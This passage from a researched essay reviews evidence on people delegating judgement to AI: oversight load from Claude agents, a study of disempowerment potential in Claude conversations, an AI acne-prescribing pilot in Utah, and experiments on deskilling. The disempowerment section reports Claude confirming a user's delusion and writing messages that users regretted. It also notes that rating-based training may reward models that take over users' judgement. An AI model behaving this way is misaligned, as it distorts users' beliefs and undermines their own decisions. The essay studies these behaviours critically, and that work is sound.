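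People who want to check everything their AI agents produce may not have time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. They kept formal authority over all the work, but in practice they had to choose which parts to check. Few workplaces use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so this is better evidence of a problem other companies may face than of how most people work now.

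### Giving up beliefs, values and actions

Most of what people delegate to Claude Code is technical. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations in which people might give up more personal judgements. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Deferring to Claude or losing a skill counts only if it has one of these results. The definition applies to one person in one situation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a society-wide loss of influence.

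A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. They point out that a patient's relationship with her doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls her access to treatment and shapes her understanding of her health. Whether the relationship disempowers her depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest.

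The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test with only four levels, so the rates below, which come from Anthropic's own summary, are approximate.

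| What the user may give up | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms her delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | She trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Across the three levels combined, about 3% of conversations showed some potential for users to give up their actions, and about 2% each for beliefs and values. These averages are low partly because about 40% of conversations involved software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

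Claude seldom had to push users to delegate their judgement. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to say next, and they rarely objected to the reply. Claude often judged someone's character or wrote a complete message for the user to send. Some users sent these messages to partners or relatives and later told Claude they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

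Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in about 1 in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people may never tell Claude that they regret a message, and may not regret it if they have adopted Claude's values.

A weakness of the rating scale is that it depends heavily on how often a user hands over decisions. A person who asks what to do dozens of times in one conversation will probably get a higher rating than the woman with the spinal condition would if she asked once about her operation, though her question might matter far more.

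Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether beliefs, values or actions were at stake. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

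This is a problem for companies that use ratings to train their models, because a model trained to please people may learn to take over their judgement. But in a test with artificial conversations, one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour overall. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. That would support Kant's prediction about what people would do without showing that they should do it.

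Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or they may have sent fewer complaints as models made fewer basic mistakes, which would have raised the share of everything else.

### What the records leave out

Logs of conversations with AI systems don't show what users did before or afterwards. Someone who asks for a breakup message might have asked three friends first, and might then send the message, rewrite it or decide to stay. Chatterji and colleagues excluded conversations that users had deleted and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. If people are more likely to delete intimate conversations, their figures will understate how often people seek personal advice.

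Shares of messages also differ from shares of people. Suppose one programmer sends 91 requests for code and nine other people each ask one question. Requests for code then make up 91% of the messages, but 90% of the people only asked questions. The distortion can be large with agents, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A survey that Anthropic linked to usage records in 2026 had a similar bias. It left out people with fewer than five sessions in the sampling period, about 30% of its respondents had computing or mathematical jobs (compared with 4% of American workers), and only 12% were women.

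All these studies come from companies analysing their own products, usually with their own models as judges. Both companies benefit if people believe AI supports users' decisions, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations. The disempowerment study shows a company will sometimes publish unwelcome results. Sharma and colleagues also released their classification prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis. Selective publication is still a concern, because nobody outside a company knows which analyses it chose not to release.

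### Prescribing in Utah

In a Utah pilot, the start-up Nolla Health began using AI on 5 October 2026 to prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces. Their weekly check-ins and the company's monthly reports to the state should provide information that chat logs lack about what happens after people hand over a decision, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

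ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out how the doctors' role will shrink:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral to a clinician |

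The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so the third cannot start before late December. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state of Utah. Claude Code's users also moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in later, but each of them decided when to do so, without first having to produce evidence as Nolla must.

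That evidence has limits. The doctors in the first stage see the AI's prescription before they judge it, and in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology trial some physicians gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong one from an AI. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the doctors wrote their own prescriptions first. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. The monthly samples could also miss mistakes. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample included none of them, though doctors would still see any that caused a reported side effect.

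These are tolerable risks for acne, since a patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin. She can also message a doctor at any time, and the AI must leave non-topical drugs to clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, so the company can still be held responsible when no doctor has approved a prescription. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to include patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Missing a complication of either infection could do much more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream, so a 10% sample that is adequate for acne might not be enough.

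## Studies of skill after people rely on AI

The doctors in the Utah pilot are there in case the AI makes mistakes, but this will help patients only as long as the doctors can still treat acne without it. Likewise, anyone who delegates a task and keeps the right to take it back can use that right only while they are still able to do the task. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task instead. It can leave people unable to reverse a delegation that was once reversible.

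The experiments that measure deskilling most reliably have been short, and the studies that follow people for longer struggle to rule out other causes.

### Randomised experiments

The largest experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some students had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

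Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice but about the same as the textbook group in the exam, so the tutor prevented the harm without improving learning.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, since most just asked it for answers. The chatbot may also have taught them badly. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that it was right only 51% of the time, and according to The Hechinger Report its method was wrong 42% of the time. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they withheld answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot mistakenly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so they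 had no reason to use it differently.

A later set of experiments makes bad teaching a less likely explanation. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for sessions of about 15 minutes. Some could consult GPT-5 while working on fractions or reading comprehension, and others worked alone. The researchers gave GPT-5 the correct solutions to the fraction problems. They then removed access to GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

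| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand on three easy problems. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

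The remaining gap may reflect missed practice rather than damage to an existing ability. Participants without AI had worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while most of those with AI had asked it for answers. Correct answers earned no extra money, so people who had used AI may also have seen little point in solving the problems themselves. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect could have worn off within an hour.

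People's results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it. Those who had access but ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than people without access, although neither group had any help. Some of the differences must therefore come from the people themselves, perhaps from how hard they were willing to try.

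*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a code library that was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted programmers scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 unassisted programmers did not.

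The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to programmers without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. Alternatively, participants may have been following the researchers' instruction to work as fast as possible. An employee who expected to use Trio every day might have asked the AI for more explanations.

Results also varied widely among the assisted programmers. The four who had the AI write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods. Still, the results fit the point that the same chatbot can be either complementary or competitive in Krakauer's sense.

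In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people recruited through one platform and told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use outside help, so some of their "unaided" scores may reflect such help.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is better known but provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People who do less work can be expected to show less brain activity, and people seldom remember sentences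 they did not compose, so these results are weak evidence for some commentators' claim that ChatGPT damages the brain.

The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Former ChatGPT users who now wrote without tools showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written without tools from the start. But the former users were writing this way for the first time in the study, while the others had already practised it three times.

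### Doctors and students over longer periods

Unlike these experiments, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks at experts who had worked with AI for months. It covers 19 Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021, their four clinics began using AI on some days to point out possible growths. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before this change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

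The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine nearly twice as many people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

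The results from examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. If the AI helps, as most trials suggest, the rate should have risen unless the new patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors were busier, or their skills had fallen further than the AI could make up for. The last explanation seems the least likely after three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss an unrelated trend, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of skill. They also suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused, which is more plausible and should be easier to reverse.

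Other evidence is more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years. When working without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. But the study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. These studies give little reason to think experienced doctors quickly lose the ability to spot adenomas.

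Students have more to lose because they are still acquiring their skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. On supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI, the time spent on the two kinds of problem did not diverge. This pattern is good evidence that many students were using chatbots, although the researchers could not observe it directly.

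The evidence that students know less is weaker. On supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would have answered a question correctly before, about 64% would now. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

The odds rose by 85% on unsupervised tests, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain opposite changes in the two settings. But the changes could have different causes. Students using AI during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, while the fall could come from something else, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures, which would affect word problems more than graphs. The records of study time and the test results also came from different groups of students, and four of the five researchers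 work for the company that owns ALEKS. Their explanation is still the most likely, mainly because it matches what happened when Bastani and colleagues assigned chatbots at random.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys cover more kinds of thinking than mathematics and code, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in office and professional jobs. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, apparently because they offloaded more of their thinking.

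Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture the effects of using AI. People who dislike thinking critically may be quicker to turn to a chatbot, and Gerlich's younger participants both used AI more and scored lower. Lee and colleagues asked about effort rather than ability, and someone who puts less thought into a routine email has not necessarily lost any ability.

People also misreport their own reliance on AI. Rismanchian and colleagues mention an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026), multiple-choice survey questions did not detect a loss of judgement that students described vividly in their own words.

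Cassee and colleagues followed 43 software engineering students who spent a term designing and building a web application in teams and were encouraged to use AI. Some students let the AI make their design decisions and then write code they could no longer evaluate. They ended up not understanding their own program, so they had to rely on the AI even more. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work.

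Other students kept their judgement or recovered it. They learned the technologies the AI was using, had it work in small steps that they could test, and edited its plans before it wrote any code. Some said that relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI had helped them do this. The study had no comparison group without AI, and students also got lost in their own code before chatbots existed. But software design involves weighing options with no single right answer, so these accounts are more relevant to higher-order judgement than tests on fractions are. They also suggest that people can reverse a loss of judgement if they notice it early.

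### Calculators and writing

Many people reply that new tools have always displaced old skills, as writing did with memorising. Calculators reduced the need for long division by hand, and few people want to go back to it. The evidence on calculators is more reassuring than critics of AI sometimes assume. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved at arithmetic on paper. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold children back.

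However, those students' teachers went on teaching arithmetic. The closest parallel is the Turkish students with the tutor, who learned as much as their classmates. Students who copy a chatbot's answers skip the lesson as well as the calculation. Rismanchian and colleagues add that someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do and whether the result makes sense, but a chatbot can take over those steps too. Similarly, someone who has a machine write for her no longer has to work out what to say.

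So the comparison shows that losing a skill can be harmless, but not that every loss will be. Much depends on how often people have to manage without the machine. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. Suppose that AI raised the Polish doctors' original rate by the same amount, to 36.4%, and that the fall to 22.4% without AI was entirely due to deskilling. If a clinic used AI in a share *p* of its examinations, its overall detection rate in per cent would be

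22.4 + 14*p*.

A clinic's overall adenoma detection rate would be higher than the original 28.4% if it used AI for more than about 43% of patients. A clinic that used AI for nearly every patient would find more adenomas despite the deskilling, while one that used it for a quarter of patients would find fewer. The calculation may overstate the benefit of AI, since Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials compared it with doctors who were already deskilled. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining each trial's design.

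A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues argue that students need to master fractions before they can learn algebra, even if they will never again add fractions by hand. A child who never learns to add fractions may be unable to go on to algebra, even though an adult would lose little by forgetting how.

The same difference affects whether a loss can be reversed. A doctor who has become less attentive can probably recover by practising, because she once knew what to look for. Someone who trained with AI from the start would have to learn the skill for the first time, from a teacher who still had it. A profession could therefore lose a skill permanently if its experienced members retired before anyone noticed that their successors lacked it. The woman with the spinal condition loses little skill by delegating a decision she will face once, but her surgeons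 judge such cases every week, so later patients would suffer if the surgeons lost their skill.

### Checking the machine without the skill

People who have lost a skill can still supervise a machine if checking is easier than doing. A student who can't solve an equation may be able to check the machine's solution by substituting it into the equation. But many of the Turkish students copied wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, which suggests that they didn't know enough to notice the errors. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the gap was largest in debugging, the skill most needed to catch an AI's errors. It was smallest in reading code, which is also useful for checking, so relying on AI may weaken some parts of supervision more than others.

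Better machines need less checking, but they also make checking harder to learn, because a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake gets little practice at recognising one. Having people do some of the work unaided could help protect their skills and would reveal whether those skills were slipping, but it may not be enough. The Polish clinics already alternated between days with AI and days without it, so if their doctors did lose skill, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

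A loss of skill would be especially hard to detect in judgements about values, because nobody can count the considerations a person has stopped noticing in a moral dilemma, the way a clinic can count adenomas. Vallor's concern that people will lose moral skill by delegating is therefore largely untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some people to consult a chatbot about everyday dilemmas for several months, then checking whether they still picked out the relevant facts in a new case and could explain their conclusions.
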